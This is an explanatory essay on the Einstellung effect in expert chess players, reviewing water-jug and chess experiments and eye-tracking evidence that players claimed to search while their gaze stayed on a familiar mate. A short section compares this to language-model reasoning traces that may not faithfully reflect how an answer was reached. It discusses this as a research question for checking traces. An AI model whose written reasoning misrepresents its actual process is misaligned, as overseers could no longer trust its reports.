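# Chess experts who say they are searching while their eyes stay on a familiar plan, and what this suggests about AI reasoning traces

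## What is the Einstellung effect, and why study it with chess players and eye tracking?

The Einstellung effect is the failure to find a better solution because a familiar one came to mind first. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Why good thoughts block better ones*, studied it in expert chess players by recording where they looked. After finding a well-known checkmate, the players said they were searching for a quicker one, but their eyes kept returning to the parts of the board that mattered for the first mate. None of them found the quicker mate. A second group of similar strength found it without much difficulty in a nearly identical position where the familiar mate no longer worked.

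Only five players looked at the position that contained both mates, so this is a small result. It is interesting mainly because what the players said they were doing did not match where their eyes went in the same few seconds.

### Luchins's water jugs

Ellis and Reingold (2014), in *The Einstellung effect in anagram problem solving*, translate the German word *Einstellung* as "attitude". Psychologists writing in English often say "set" or "mental set" instead. The American psychologist Abraham Luchins published the standard demonstration of the effect in 1942. According to Shulman (1951), in *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving*, Zener and Duncker had already run unpublished experiments in Berlin between 1925 and 1930 in which people got used to solving problems in one way and then overlooked an obvious, simpler way.

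Luchins used arithmetic problems about imaginary water jugs. In each problem, you have three jugs of known capacity, unlimited water, and a target amount to measure out. Suppose the jugs hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100. You fill the 127-unit jug, pour from it into the 21-unit jug (leaving 106), and then fill the 3-unit jug from it twice (leaving 100). If the jugs are A, B and C, the formula is B − A − 2C. Luchins gave people five introductory problems that could all be solved with this formula.

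Luchins then changed the jugs to 23, 49 and 3 units and the target to 20. The recipe still works, since 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20, but so does 23 − 3. This is a two-solution problem, with a familiar solution that people notice first and an optimal solution that is better but less familiar. *Inflexibility of experts—Reality or myth?* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) reports that over 80% of Luchins's participants missed the shorter method and kept using the longer one.

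That figure alone is weaker evidence than it looks. Shulman pointed out that the long recipe takes only a few seconds once you know it, and that looking for a shortcut would probably take longer. So the participants may have been sensible to reuse the recipe.

The next problem in the series makes it hard to believe that people stuck to the recipe just to save effort. In the version that DePaul University's *The water jar problem (Luchins, 1942)* reproduces, the jugs hold 28, 76 and 3 units and the target is 25. The recipe now gives 42, which is wrong, while 28 − 3 gives the answer. This is a one-solution problem, nearly the same as the earlier ones but altered so that only the optimal solution works. Someone who had used the recipe just to save effort should have dropped it here and done the subtraction. Bilalić and colleagues report that 64% failed to solve the problem at all. In a control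 group that had skipped the five introductory problems, only 5% failed, so the practice caused the difficulty, not the subtraction itself.

### Why chess

Solving five jug problems doesn't make someone an expert, so it's not obvious that the effect should carry over to people with years of knowledge. Experts have well-practiced routines that might be hard to interrupt, but they also know more alternatives and notice finer differences between situations.

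Bilalić and colleagues thought the existing evidence on experts was poor. Researchers had found that strong bridge players struggled to adapt to deep changes in the game's rules, that waitresses and bartenders misjudged the water surface in a tilted container, and that people who knew a lot about baseball did worse on word puzzles whose clues misleadingly suggested baseball. Bilalić and colleagues objected that each study tested experts on tasks outside their expertise, such as asking bartenders to draw water levels when their skill is in carrying drinks. (A better-controlled repeat of the tilted-container study also found the opposite result.) Researchers can test chess players within their expertise by giving them a chess problem.

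Chess also has an unusually good measure of skill, the Elo rating, which is calculated from a player's results against opponents of known strength. The studies here use a mean rating of 1500 and a standard deviation of 200, so a player rated 2100 is three standard deviations above the mean. The table below lists the classes of player.

| Class | Rating | Standard deviations above the mean (approximate) |
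|---|---|---|
| Class C | 1400–1600 | 0 |
| Class B | 1600–1800 | 1 |
| Class A | 1800–2000 | 2 |
| Candidate Master | 2000–2200 | 3 |
| Master | 2200–2400 | 4 |
| International Master | 2400–2500 | 5 |
| Grandmaster | above 2500 | 5.5 |

The bands come from the United States Chess Federation, whose scale is comparable to Elo. The 2000–2200 band is usually called "Expert", but Bilalić and colleagues call it "Candidate Master" because they count everyone at that level or above as an expert.

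*The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) puts a player's chance of losing to someone three standard deviations weaker at close to zero. The rating scale also lets the researchers measure how much a familiar solution harms performance, which Luchins could not do. They can compare strong players who have the familiar solution in front of them with weaker players who don't, and find the level at which the two groups perform alike. In their main experiment, the strong players performed like players about three standard deviations weaker.

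Chess also lets researchers compare solutions objectively. Two strong players may disagree about the best move in an ordinary game, but if a position contains forced checkmates (attacks on the king that the opponent cannot escape whatever they play), you can count how many moves each one takes. Bilalić and colleagues asked players for the shortest way to win rather than the best move, since a player could reasonably object that a forced win in three moves is no better than one in five.

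Finally, skilled chess players already know familiar solutions from years of play, so the researcher can skip the introductory problems that would otherwise teach them. The most important one here is the smothered mate, in which a player gives up the queen, the strongest piece, to lure an enemy piece onto the king's last escape square, and then gives checkmate with a knight. Young players all learn it, and it's memorable.

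### Saariluoma's chess version

In 1990, the Finnish psychologist Pertti Saariluoma applied Luchins's design to chess. He was interested in how players decide what to think about. He later wrote in *Chess and content-oriented psychology of thinking* (Saariluoma, 2001) that the tree of possible moves is normally far too wide for a person to search, so players think about only a few small parts of it. If a familiar pattern determines which parts they pick, they may never consider a better move elsewhere in the tree.

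In the first of two relevant experiments, which Bilalić and colleagues describe, twelve players solved four problems by smothered mate. They then saw a position where smothered mate still worked but there were also two shorter solutions. Ten of the twelve missed both of these. The exceptions were a master and a grandmaster.

Saariluoma then had half the players practise problems that used one of the shorter solutions, had the other half practise problems that used the other, and showed everyone the earlier position again. Players now found the shorter solution they had practised but missed the other one, so the practice seems to have helped them past their first fixation but created a new one.

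The second experiment used a wider range of positions and two matched groups of six players. One group saw positions with both a familiar solution and an optimal one, and chose the familiar solution 67% of the time and the optimal one 11% of the time. The other group saw the same positions with one piece moved so that the familiar solution failed, and they found the optimal solution 69% of the time. The optimal solution was the same in both versions, so difficulty alone can't explain the difference.

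This evidence has other problems besides the size of the groups. Saariluoma never gave the players who missed a solution a one-solution problem afterwards, so we can't tell whether the familiar mate got in the way for any individual player or whether that player just didn't know the other idea. The matched group helps answer this only for the players on average. He also told players to find a mate as fast as possible, which gave them a reason to stop at the first one they saw. Most of the players were not very strong, and only three had a rating above 2100.

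Hurry may not fully explain the mistake, though. The Independent's *Chess*, a newspaper article about this research, describes what usually happened with one of Saariluoma's positions. A reasonably good player spots the smothered mate and announces mate in five. The experimenter asks whether there is a faster way. The player looks a little longer and says there isn't, and even strong players may deny that a faster mate exists after being told that it does. The faster mate takes four moves. It begins with the same two moves and then takes a piece with check, which is the kind of move players normally consider early. The account is anecdotal and gives no numbers, but in it the player misses the faster mate even after being asked directly to look again.

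### Listening to players and watching their eyes

One way to learn what a player is doing while staring at the board is to ask for a think-aloud report, which is what a person says while solving a problem. People who describe their thinking afterwards have a chance to tidy it up. In the 2008 experiment that measured the size of the effect, Bilalić and colleagues showed each player a position on a laptop in a quiet room, set no time limit, and recorded them after asking them to talk as they worked. The recordings showed that every player noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for a shorter solution.

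Bilalić and McLeod (2014) write in *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* that verbal reports didn't explain why so many players failed to find the better solution, so in 2007 they used an infrared camera to track players' eyes.

When people study a still picture, their eyes pause on one spot, jump to another, and pause again. Each pause is called a fixation, and an eye tracker records where it fell and how long it lasted. In Ellis and Reingold's anagram study, for example, people sat 60 cm from the screen with their chin on a rest. The tracker took 1,000 readings a second, with an error of under half a degree, or about half a centimetre on the screen.

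To use fixations as evidence about problem solving, researchers have to decide which part of the picture each one belongs to. Ellis and Reingold drew a circle around each item in their display and assigned a fixation to an item if it landed inside that item's circle; 1.8% of fixations landed outside every circle. They then grouped the fixations into dwells, each consisting of one or more consecutive fixations on the same region. Assigning fixations is easier on a chessboard because it is already divided into squares. The familiar mate and the shorter one also depend on partly different squares, so a researcher can add up the time a player spends looking at each set.

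Looking at a square is decent evidence that a player is thinking about it, but not looking is weaker evidence that they aren't, because a strong player can certainly think about a square without looking at it. In blindfold chess, which Saariluoma discusses in his 2001 paper, players follow whole games without seeing a board.

### Reasoning traces

Many language models also write a sort of running commentary, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before their final answer. A trace is faithful to the extent that it reflects the computation that produced the answer. A trace can be sensible, well written and end in the right answer without being faithful.

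Reasoning traces often include statements that the model will now look for another approach. The chess players said much the same thing, apparently in good faith, but their reports were a poor guide to where they were looking. This raises the question of whether a model that writes about alternatives is still choosing between them or whether its answer is already fixed.

We can't answer this from the chess result, because models differ from players in at least one way that could matter a lot. A model takes in the words it has already written as it produces the next ones, so the trace can be part of how it reaches the answer. What a player says aloud may play no part in how they choose a move. The chess studies do suggest comparing the commentary with a second record. Models have no eyes to track, but the second record could be a model's internal activations, or the answer it gives when someone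 cuts the trace short.

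## How strongly does a familiar solution block a better one?

*Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) reports three experiments measuring how much a familiar solution impairs an expert's performance. Its best-known figure, a loss of about three standard deviations of skill, first came from a single chess position.

### The position and its two mates

In chess notation, each square has a letter and a number, and K, Q, R and N stand for king, queen, rook and knight. An x marks a capture, + marks a check, and ++ marks a check from two pieces at once. In this position, White moves first and has a queen on e2, a knight on g5 and a bishop on b2. Black's king is on g8. The table gives White's move and then Black's reply.

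| Move | Smothered mate | Shorter mate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qe6+ Kh8 | Qe6+ Kh8 |
| 2 | Nf7+ Kg8 | Qh6 Rd7 |
| 3 | Nh6++ Kh8 | Qxh7 mate |
| 4 | Qg8+ Rxg8 | |
| 5 | Nf7 mate | |

In the smothered mate, the queen's check drives the king into the corner. The knight checks from f7, the king steps back to g8, and the knight jumps to h6, so that the queen and knight both give check. The king has to return to the corner. White then puts the queen next to it on g8. The king can't take the queen because the knight protects it, so the rook has to, which fills the king's last escape square. The knight goes back to f7 and gives mate.

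The shorter mate starts with the same check, but then the queen goes to h6. Black's pawn on g7 can't take it, because that would open the line from White's bishop on b2 to the black king. White now threatens mate on both g7 and h7, and Black can't stop both. If the rook goes to d7 to guard g7, the queen mates on h7, and if the king goes to g8, the queen mates on g7.

Qh6 may be harder to think of because it isn't a check, whereas every White move in the smothered mate is. The two lines also share their first move, so a player has to spot the better idea in an imagined position rather than the one on the screen.

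Bilalić and colleagues made the one-solution problem by moving a black bishop from c6 to h5. From there it guards f7 and can take the knight, which prevents the smothered mate but not the shorter one.

The smothered mate was a good choice of familiar solution because chess players know it well. The chess historian Edward Winter gives a game from 1884 in which the champion Wilhelm Steinitz, playing 22 opponents at once, announced mate in five by the same manoeuvre on the other side of the board. Steinitz called it an ordinary version of the smothered mate, which was already centuries old.

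### Who found the shorter mate

The players came from chess clubs in Oxford, Tuzla and Sarajevo and from the 2003 Bosnian team championship. The experts tried the two-solution problem first, and those who missed the shorter mate then tried the one-solution problem. The weaker players tried only the one-solution problem.

| Class | Players | Found the shorter mate, two-solution problem | Found it, one-solution problem |
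|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster | 6 | 100% | not tested |
| International Master | 6 | 50% | 100% |
| Master | 11 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Master | 11 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 8 | not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 8 | not tested | 13% |
| Class C | 8 | not tested | 0% |

Of the 34 experts, 23 missed the shorter mate, but all 23 found it once the bishop had moved. So each of them was capable of finding it, which Saariluoma's experiments couldn't establish for individual players.

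The three-standard-deviation figure comes from matching the experts' scores in the third column with the weaker players' scores in the fourth. The International Masters' 50% is closest to the Class A players' 63%, the Masters' 18% is close to the Class B players' 13%, and Candidate Masters and Class C players both scored zero. The two groups in each pair are three standard deviations apart in skill.

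These matches are rough. Only one of the eight Class B players succeeded (13%), so a second success would have doubled the rate. The match between Candidate Masters and Class C is particularly weak, because players below Class C would presumably have scored zero too. The true loss for Candidate Masters could therefore be larger than three standard deviations. It could also be somewhat smaller, because Class B scored close to zero as well.

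*Chess databases as a research vehicle in psychology* (Vaci and Bilalić, 2016) describes the rating scale's mean and standard deviation as theoretical values, so it may be safer to give the loss as about 600 rating points rather than in standard deviations. For comparison, the same paper says that experts who have to play outside their area of specialization perform almost two standard deviations below their usual level.

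There's better support for the claim that stronger players resist the effect more. Bilalić and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the experts' ratings and found that each drop of 100 points cut the odds of finding the shorter mate by a factor of 3.67. (The slope is more useful than the predicted success rates, which seem too low. The model gives a Grandmaster rated 2550 a 64% chance, while all six Grandmasters succeeded.)

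None of the six Grandmasters tested showed any sign of the effect. Grandmasters in general could still be susceptible, because if their true success rate were 80%, all six would succeed about one time in four.

Bilalić and colleagues gave the two-solution problem to a number of players below Candidate Master level, and all of them failed. You might expect weak players to do better than that if familiarity with the smothered mate is the problem, since they have less of a habit to overcome.

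The experts always saw the one-solution problem second, after studying almost the same position, and this seems to have slowed them down. Bilalić and colleagues report in their 2010 review that experts who had already tried the two-solution problem took 78 seconds to solve the one-solution problem, while a group of similar strength who hadn't seen the earlier problem took 37 seconds. The smothered mate apparently kept distracting players for a while after it had stopped working. This makes it less likely that the experts solved the second problem because of the extra time rather than because the smothered mate had been removed.

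The chess players were less rigid than Luchins's participants, most of whom failed his one-solution jug problem. Bilalić and colleagues accept this and add that it would be very surprising if expert players couldn't find a mate in three.

### How long they looked

After noticing the smothered mate, all the experts searched briefly for a shorter one. The Grandmasters found it after a median of 7 seconds of further search. The International Masters who found it took 9 seconds, and the Masters who found it took 10. Among those who missed it, the International Masters gave up after 9 seconds and the Masters and Candidate Masters after 8, and they declared the smothered mate the answer.

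Bilalić and colleagues conclude that the stronger players didn't succeed by looking for longer. This seems right, but it doesn't show that the weaker players looked for long enough. Each player's time ends when they find the mate or give up, so a player who gave up after 8 seconds might have found the mate after 40.

The times on the one-solution problem suggest that many players needed longer. International Masters took 23 seconds on average to find the shorter mate, Masters 44 seconds and Candidate Masters 120 seconds. A Candidate Master would be unlikely to find such a move in 8 seconds, even without a familiar idea in the way. The comparison isn't exact, because it compares averages with medians and the earlier problem had probably slowed these players down. But even the group that hadn't seen the earlier problem took 37 seconds, more than four times as long as the failed searches.

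Part of the harm may be that players who already have a forced mate stop looking too soon. Bilalić and colleagues point out that the smothered mate does win, so players get no sign that anything is wrong with their answer. They may have looked further only because chess players habitually double-check, the instructions asked for the shortest win, and people in an experiment suspect a trick.

Other experts underestimated this effect. Bilalić and colleagues showed both mates to twelve players with an average rating of 2231 and asked them what percentage of each class would find the shorter one. They guessed 86% of International Masters, 74% of Masters and 59% of Candidate Masters, but the actual figures were 50%, 18% and 0%. One of them said "No Master would miss" it. Bilalić and colleagues read this as evidence that the effect is hidden even from people who are subject to it. Some of the error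 is probably due to hindsight, because the twelve already knew the answer when they judged how hard it was to find.

### Asking for the best move instead

A result from one position with an unusually memorable mate might not generalise, so Bilalić and colleagues used five positions in their second experiment, three of them from Saariluoma's set. They asked players for the best move, as in a real game. The familiar and optimal solutions now began with different moves. In one position, a familiar knight check wins a rook for a knight, while a queen sacrifice forces mate two moves later.

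Thirty-six new experts, twelve in each of three groups, had up to five minutes per position. The 24 weaker players from the first experiment tried the one-solution versions. One position was much easier than the others, so the table gives the average success rate on the remaining four.

| Experts, two-solution problems | Success | Weaker players, one-solution problems | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
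| International Masters and Grandmasters | 92% | Class A | 91% |
| Masters | 69% | Class B | 66% |
| Candidate Masters | 35% | Class C | 47% |

The rows again pair groups about three standard deviations apart. The evidence for that figure is stronger than in the first experiment because each percentage for the experts comes from 48 attempts and no group scored zero. As before, every expert who missed an optimal solution found it in the one-solution version. A drop of 100 rating points divided the odds of success by 1.82, a smaller effect than in the first experiment.

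The easy position shows how much the effect depends on difficulty. All the experts found its optimal solution despite the familiar one. Fewer than half of the Class C players did, although all of them could solve the version with only one solution. The effect can therefore appear in average players on a problem that is easy for Candidate Masters, and in Candidate Masters on one that is easy for Grandmasters. Harder problems seem to produce it in Grandmasters too. In another of the positions, a quarter of the International Masters and Grandmasters missed the best move, even though the familiar move led to a forced loss.

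Unlike in the first experiment, the think-aloud reports showed that some players saw the optimal solution straight away, before the supposedly more familiar one. On average this happened in 50% of attempts by International Masters and Grandmasters, 25% by Masters and 9% by Candidate Masters. So the strongest players' success came partly from not thinking of the familiar solution first.

Stronger players found the optimal solution more often even when they didn't see it immediately. In three positions, some players had seen it immediately, and Bilalić and colleagues excluded those attempts. Among the remaining attempts at these positions, International Masters and Grandmasters succeeded in 11 of 12, Masters in 13 of 24 and Candidate Masters in 11 of 32. Search times differed little between success and failure. Candidate Masters, for example, spent a median of 20 seconds when they found the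 solution and 22 when they didn't.

The twelve experts who made predictions for the first experiment also made them for this one. They were nearly right about the strongest group (97% predicted, 92% actual) but again greatly overestimated Candidate Masters (73% predicted, 35% actual).

### When a familiar objection gets in the way

The second experiment did not settle whether the strongest players were more flexible or just knew the "less familiar" solutions better. For the third experiment, Bilalić and colleagues recruited twelve specialists in one line of opening play, who should all have known its standard ideas. Five were Grandmasters, four were Masters and three were Candidate Masters. The problems were about long-term plans rather than forced wins.

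Players had ten minutes for each position. In the first, Black's right plan was to push a pawn to g5. In the second, White's bishop stood on e2 instead of d3, which made the push bad. Everyone solved both. In the third, the bishop was still on e2, but the push was good again because one of White's knights was on b3 instead of d4 and could no longer reach f3, where it would have helped White fight the plan.

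Four of the five Grandmasters found the push in the third position, and none of the other seven players did. Most players mentioned the push but rejected it. The Grandmasters who succeeded weren't happy with the other plans either, so they went back to the push and noticed what the knight's new position had changed.

This failure differs somewhat from missing the shorter mate, because the players had thought of the right move but a familiar objection put them off. This result is also the least secure of the three. *Science of Chess*, a blog on the chess site Lichess, finds this part of the work less satisfying because the group was small and much depended on fine details of the position. There was also no comparison group that saw the third position without the second, so the position may have been hard for players below Grandmaster level whether or not they had just rejected the same plan.

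### Memory and the first idea

To explain the results, Bilalić and colleagues propose that a player first recalls a solution from memory and then searches briefly for a better one. They consider three theories of how the recall works.

According to chunking theory, players store patterns of pieces, called chunks, along with the moves and plans that go with them. A later version, template theory, adds larger patterns with slots for details that vary. The smothered mate comes up in many settings, so players have linked it to many chunks and recall it easily. The queen move to h6 comes up less often and is linked to fewer chunks.

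ACT-R, a model of thinking associated with the psychologist John Anderson, describes skill as a large set of rules, called productions, that connect situations to actions. Rules gain strength when they produce good results, and the strongest rule that fits the situation determines the action. In the psychologist Gordon Logan's instance theory, each problem a person solves leaves its own memory. Those memories race against one another and against a general method for working out the answer, so someone who has seen hundreds of smothered mates has hundreds of memories in the race.

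All three theories can explain why the familiar solution came to mind first and why stronger players still found the better one. Grandmasters have probably seen the rarer pattern more often, so for them it has more links, a stronger rule or more stored memories. This means it can come to mind in the few seconds they spend looking.

The theories differ in how they account for attempts in which a player saw the rarer solution first. This happened in half of the strongest group's attempts in the second experiment, but it should happen only occasionally if past frequency or success decides which idea comes to mind first. Bilalić and colleagues think template theory explains the result best, because in that theory recall depends on small details of the position. They cite memory experiments in which players remembered a position less well after researchers had shifted part of it or replaced it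 with its mirror image, which suggests that players store the exact squares.

This is weak evidence for template theory. Bilalić and colleagues say the other two theories could probably fit the result with some additions. None of the experiments measured how often each player had met either solution, so the "less familiar" move may not have been less familiar to a particular Grandmaster. *Science of Chess* also leaves open whether Grandmasters escape the familiar solution because they know more patterns, are better at setting aside an easy answer, or are more motivated.

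Slow recall and a short search would be enough to make a Candidate Master miss the shorter mate, even if the smothered mate didn't influence the search. To tell whether it did, we would need to know which parts of the board the players who failed were considering during those few seconds, and their think-aloud reports didn't settle that.

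## Where did the players look while they said they were searching?

Bilalić and colleagues gave the smothered-mate problem to new players, tracked their eyes, and published the results in *Cognition* in 2008 as *Why good thoughts block better ones*. (Two of them later reused the title for a *Scientific American* article about the same experiment.) The researchers concluded that the familiar solution influences the search by affecting which parts of the position players pay attention to.

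### The two groups

All the new players were Candidate Masters, the lowest of the expert classes. One group of five tried the two-solution problem, and a separate group tried the one-solution problem. As in the earlier experiment, nobody in the first group found the shorter mate, and everybody in the second group did.

Candidate Masters were a convenient choice because all 11 in the earlier experiment had shown the effect, so the researchers could expect nearly every new player to show it too. But the camera never recorded anyone who saw the smothered mate and then found a better solution. A Grandmaster's eye movements on the same board might have shown what a successful search looks like. Without them, we have to compare players who failed on one board with players who succeeded on a slightly different one.

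Five players is also a very small sample. Even if 45% of Candidate Masters could find the shorter mate, a group of five would all miss it about one time in 20. Including the 11 earlier failures on the same position lowers that 45% to about 17%, so it's fairly safe to say that Candidate Masters rarely find this mate. But the gaze data come from the five players alone.

All five said the smothered mate was the fastest win. Bilalić and colleagues report in their 2014 article that they then showed these players the one-solution board. The players solved it without trouble, and were shocked to hear that the same mate had been there the first time. One insisted that it must have been a different problem: "I would have noticed such a simple solution." That's only one person's reaction, but it would be an odd thing to say if he had earlier considered moving the queen to h6 and dismissed it.

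It's less clear how long the five players searched. The 2014 magazine article says they took an average of 37 seconds to declare the smothered mate the fastest. Bilalić and colleagues' 2010 review gives the same figure for the time experts took to solve the one-solution problem when they hadn't seen the other board. If both figures are right, the two groups spent about the same time on average, but only the players whose board had no smothered mate found the faster mate. That would count heavily against the idea that players fail just because they stop looking too soon. But it would be quite a coincidence for the two averages to match, and the magazine article may have attached the number to the wrong group.

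### Which squares counted

Bilalić and colleagues picked squares that they considered crucial to only one of the two mates: f7, g8 and g5 for the smothered mate, and b2, h6, h7 and g7 for the shorter mate. Neither set includes e6, presumably because both mates start with the queen's check there.

If you follow the moves, though, most of the seven squares turn out to matter in both mates.

| Square | Counted as | Role in the smothered mate | Role in the shorter mate |
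|---|---|---|---|
| f7 | Familiar | The knight checks from here and later gives mate from here | None after the first check, which passes over it |
| g8 | Familiar | White gives up the queen here and Black's rook fills the square | Black's king starts here and may come back |
| g5 | Familiar | The knight starts here | The knight stays here and guards h7 |
| b2 | Optimal | None | The bishop stops the g7 pawn from taking the queen, and guards g7 |
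| h6 | Optimal | The knight gives the double check from here | The queen makes its key move to this square |
| h7 | Optimal | One of Black's own pieces blocks the king here | The queen can give mate here |
| g7 | Optimal | Black's own pawn blocks the king here | The queen can give mate here |

The knight on g5 is a particular problem because it stops Black's king from taking the queen after the queen captures on h7. Bilalić and colleagues' notes on the one-solution position even include a line in which this knight captures on h7 and gives mate. They may have counted g5 as a smothered-mate square because the knight moves in the smothered mate and stays where it is in the shorter one, but a player working out the shorter mate would also have good reason to look at g5. The square g8 is at least as ambiguous, because Black's king starts there and anyone looking for any checkmate will look at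 the king.

Players thinking about either mate would look at two of the three "familiar" squares, so a lot of time on those squares is weaker evidence than it seems. Very little time on the "optimal" squares is stronger evidence than it seems, because even someone just going over the smothered mate would have some reason to look at h6, h7 and g7, which would add to the optimal total.

It makes little difference that there are three familiar squares and four optimal ones. If players had spread their gaze evenly over the board, the two sets would have received about 5% and 6% of it. Separate figures for f7 and b2 would have been more useful than the totals, because these are the only squares that clearly belong to just one mate. The bishop on b2 is also far from the other six squares. Those are close together around Black's king, so a small tracking error could put a fixation in the wrong set.

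### Dividing up the time

Players took different amounts of time, so the researchers couldn't average their gaze second by second. They analysed the first 10 seconds and the last 5 seconds before the player announced an answer as separate periods, and divided the time in between into four equal parts. Each part would last 5.5 seconds for a player who took 37 seconds and 20 seconds for one who took 95.

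The middle quarters matter most for judging what players did while searching, because that is when they should mostly have been looking for an alternative to the smothered mate. During the first 10 seconds they were presumably discovering the mate, so you'd expect them to look at its squares. In the last 5 seconds they were about to give it as their answer and may have been checking it again.

Even then, the windows only loosely match the times when players said they were searching. The researchers measured the windows from the start and end of each attempt, not from the moment when a player said they would look for a shorter mate, so some players may still have been working through the smothered mate in the first quarter. The curves are also averages over the group, so they can't show what a particular player was looking at while saying a particular thing.

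### What the gaze curves show

In the two-solution group, players kept looking at the smothered-mate squares the whole time they believed they were looking for alternatives. They spent little time on the squares for the shorter mate. In their review, Bilalić and colleagues plot a curve for each set of squares, which shows that players still looked at the smothered-mate squares a good deal right up to when they answered.

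The scale on the graph stops at 50%, so players spent at least half of every window looking at something other than f7, g8 and g5. The two curves don't show where else they looked, which could have been e6, the corner square h8, Black's rook, or pieces that have nothing to do with either mate. A player who was trying out a third idea that didn't work would have added nothing to either curve. The data are therefore decent evidence that the players didn't look much at the squares they needed, but weaker evidence that they weren't looking for alternatives at all.

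The one-solution group behaved differently, according to the 2010 review. These players at first looked equally at the solution's squares and other squares. Shortly before they announced the shorter mate, they began to concentrate on its key squares.

Bilalić and colleagues describe the beginning differently in their 2014 magazine article. There, players on the one-solution board first looked at the squares and pieces for the smothered mate, realised that it wouldn't work, and then turned to other squares. The article may be describing the five players who had already seen the two-solution board, who would have had more reason to start with the smothered mate. Or it may be a looser summary of the same data, since its graphs merge the four quarters into one "middle" period. The review is probably the better guide because it keeps the finer time windows.

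The players' late shift of gaze to the key squares is hard to interpret. A player who suddenly thinks of putting the queen on h6 will naturally look at h6, g7 and h7 to check that it works before saying anything. So the players may have looked at those squares because they had found the mate, or looking there may have helped them find it. The curve would look much the same in both cases. The last window is only 5 seconds long and the quarter before it varies in length, so it's difficult to tell whether the looking or the discovery came first.

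The 2014 article also claims that people experiencing the effect are literally blind to details that could help them. That's too strong for these results. The players spent a little time looking at the optimal squares, and one of those squares is next to the king they were trying to trap.

### The cost of having seen the other board

Experts took 78 seconds to solve the one-solution problem if they had already tried the other board, compared with 37 seconds if they hadn't. Bilalić and colleagues call this paradoxical at first sight, because the slower group knew the position better, and attribute it to lingering distraction from the smothered mate. The delay is also a good reason to use separate groups in the eye-tracking experiment, since players who have tried the first board don't come to the second one fresh.

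The 78-second figure probably comes from the earlier experiment, not from the five players whose eyes the researchers tracked. The class averages from that experiment combine to 78 seconds for the 23 players who had missed the shorter mate, and the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

If that's right, the size of the after-effect depends a lot on who was in the fresh group, which Bilalić and colleagues describe as comparable in skill. If that group had a similar mix of classes, the earlier problem roughly doubled the solving time. If it had only Candidate Masters, like the groups in the eye-tracking experiment, its 37 seconds should be compared with the earlier Candidate Masters' 120, and the earlier problem would have more than tripled the time.

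The delay could also have a more ordinary explanation than a lingering distraction. The slower players had just told an experimenter that there was no quicker win, and then saw a board that looked almost the same. They may have spent time working out what had changed or checking whether the smothered mate still worked, which would be sensible. Testing a group that first saw a similar board without any smothered mate would help separate these sources of delay from the influence of the familiar solution itself.

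### From recognition to attention

Bilalić and colleagues explain the failure with the idea of a schema, which here means the stored knowledge a person has for dealing with a familiar kind of situation. Applied to the chess problem, their account goes roughly like this:

1. The player recognises the position as one where a smothered mate might work.
2. This activates the smothered-mate schema, including its usual moves and the squares they depend on.
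3. The schema directs the player's attention to features that matter for the smothered mate, such as f7, and away from features that don't, such as the bishop on b2.
4. The player therefore mostly picks up information that fits the smothered mate. This makes the schema seem like the right one, keeps it active, and makes it less likely that the player will consider anything else.

The fourth step leads back to the third, so the process sustains itself. The player thinks they are examining the position with an open mind and can't tell that their attention is selective, so the process doesn't require dishonesty or laziness.

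This account explains why moving a single bishop makes such a difference. On the two-solution board the smothered mate works, so every look at f7 confirms the plan. On the one-solution board Black's bishop guards f7, so players with the same habit of looking there see that the plan fails and have a reason to drop it.

In the accepted manuscript of their review, Bilalić and colleagues add that people may also notice things that don't fit the schema and then discard them. A player who considers the bishop on b2 and rejects it might look at it for quite a while, whereas one who never notices it will probably spend little time looking at it. The low optimal curve fits a failure to notice better. The opening specialists in the earlier research were closer to noticing and discarding, since they mentioned the right pawn push and then talked themselves out of it.

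My main doubt about the mechanism would be the same for any gaze record of this kind, 

which is that it doesn't separate cause from consequence. Attention to the smothered mate may have stopped players from thinking of the queen move. But a player who hasn't thought of the queen move, for whatever reason, has no particular cause to look at h6 or b2, and may go back over the mate they already have because they can't think of anything else. Slow recall of the rarer idea would then produce the same gaze curves without any help from the schema. An experimenter could test this by drawing players' eyes to b2 and h6, for example by briefly highlighting them, and seeing whether more players found the mate.

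The after-effect is somewhat better evidence that the familiar idea actively interferes. If players were only slow to recall the shorter mate, a first attempt at nearly the same position should not have hurt and might even have helped, yet they were slower. But the more ordinary explanations for the delay still apply, and the comparison is between two groups of people.

### How far the researchers extend the mechanism

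Bilalić and colleagues see the effect as the downside of a usually useful habit, which is handling familiar situations in familiar ways. In complicated situations, a good enough answer is often the best people can hope for. They also suggest that the same mechanism may cause many other biases, including people's tendency to look for evidence that supports what they already believe.

The closest parallel they give is from medicine. Radiologists who have found one abnormality on a chest X-ray often miss a second one, but see it right away if it is the only one. In the two versions of the chess problem, players similarly miss a solution that is in plain view, but can find it when the competing answer is removed.

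Other examples seem less similar to the chess case. In one memory experiment, people given the names of some American states as examples recalled fewer states than people given none. The missing names weren't in front of them, so selective looking can't explain the result, although something similar might happen when people search their memory. In another experiment, people who saw a black three of hearts for as long as a second often reported a red one. They were looking straight at the card, so the error must have come from how they interpreted it.

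Bilalić and colleagues say the common mechanism they propose still needs testing. One test they suggest is to return to Luchins's water-jug problems and record people's eye movements and think-aloud reports while they fail to solve the final one.

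## Has the finding been repeated, and when does it fail?

In *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, Sheridan and Reingold (2013) recorded the eye movements of players who noticed a familiar move and then chose a better one on the same board, which the 2008 experiment had not done. These players gradually looked away from the familiar move, while those who chose it kept looking at it, as in 2008. But nobody asked the players what they were thinking until the experiment was over, so it didn't test whether they would say they were searching while still looking at the familiar move.

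### The second chess experiment

Sheridan and Reingold recruited 17 experts and 17 novices from online forums and chess clubs in Toronto and Mississauga. The novices were unrated but active club players. The experts' Canadian federation ratings averaged 2223 and ranged from 1876 to 2580, so at least one was below the 2000 minimum that Bilalić and colleagues require for experts.

Each player chose White's best move in 12 positions, with up to three minutes for each. Eight were there to disguise the purpose of the experiment. The other four seemed to offer a familiar checkmate in one corner of the board, but Black's defenders prevented it, and the best move was somewhere else. One of the four looked like a smothered mate in which White gives up a rook instead of the queen. The mate failed because a black bishop on h5 guarded f7, the same defence that Bilalić and colleagues used in their one-solution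 problem.

The four positions differed in how bad the familiar move was. In the first, the familiar move, bishop to a7, gave check and improved White's position, but a quiet knight move was stronger. In the other three, the familiar move was a blunder that lost material or badly weakened White's position.

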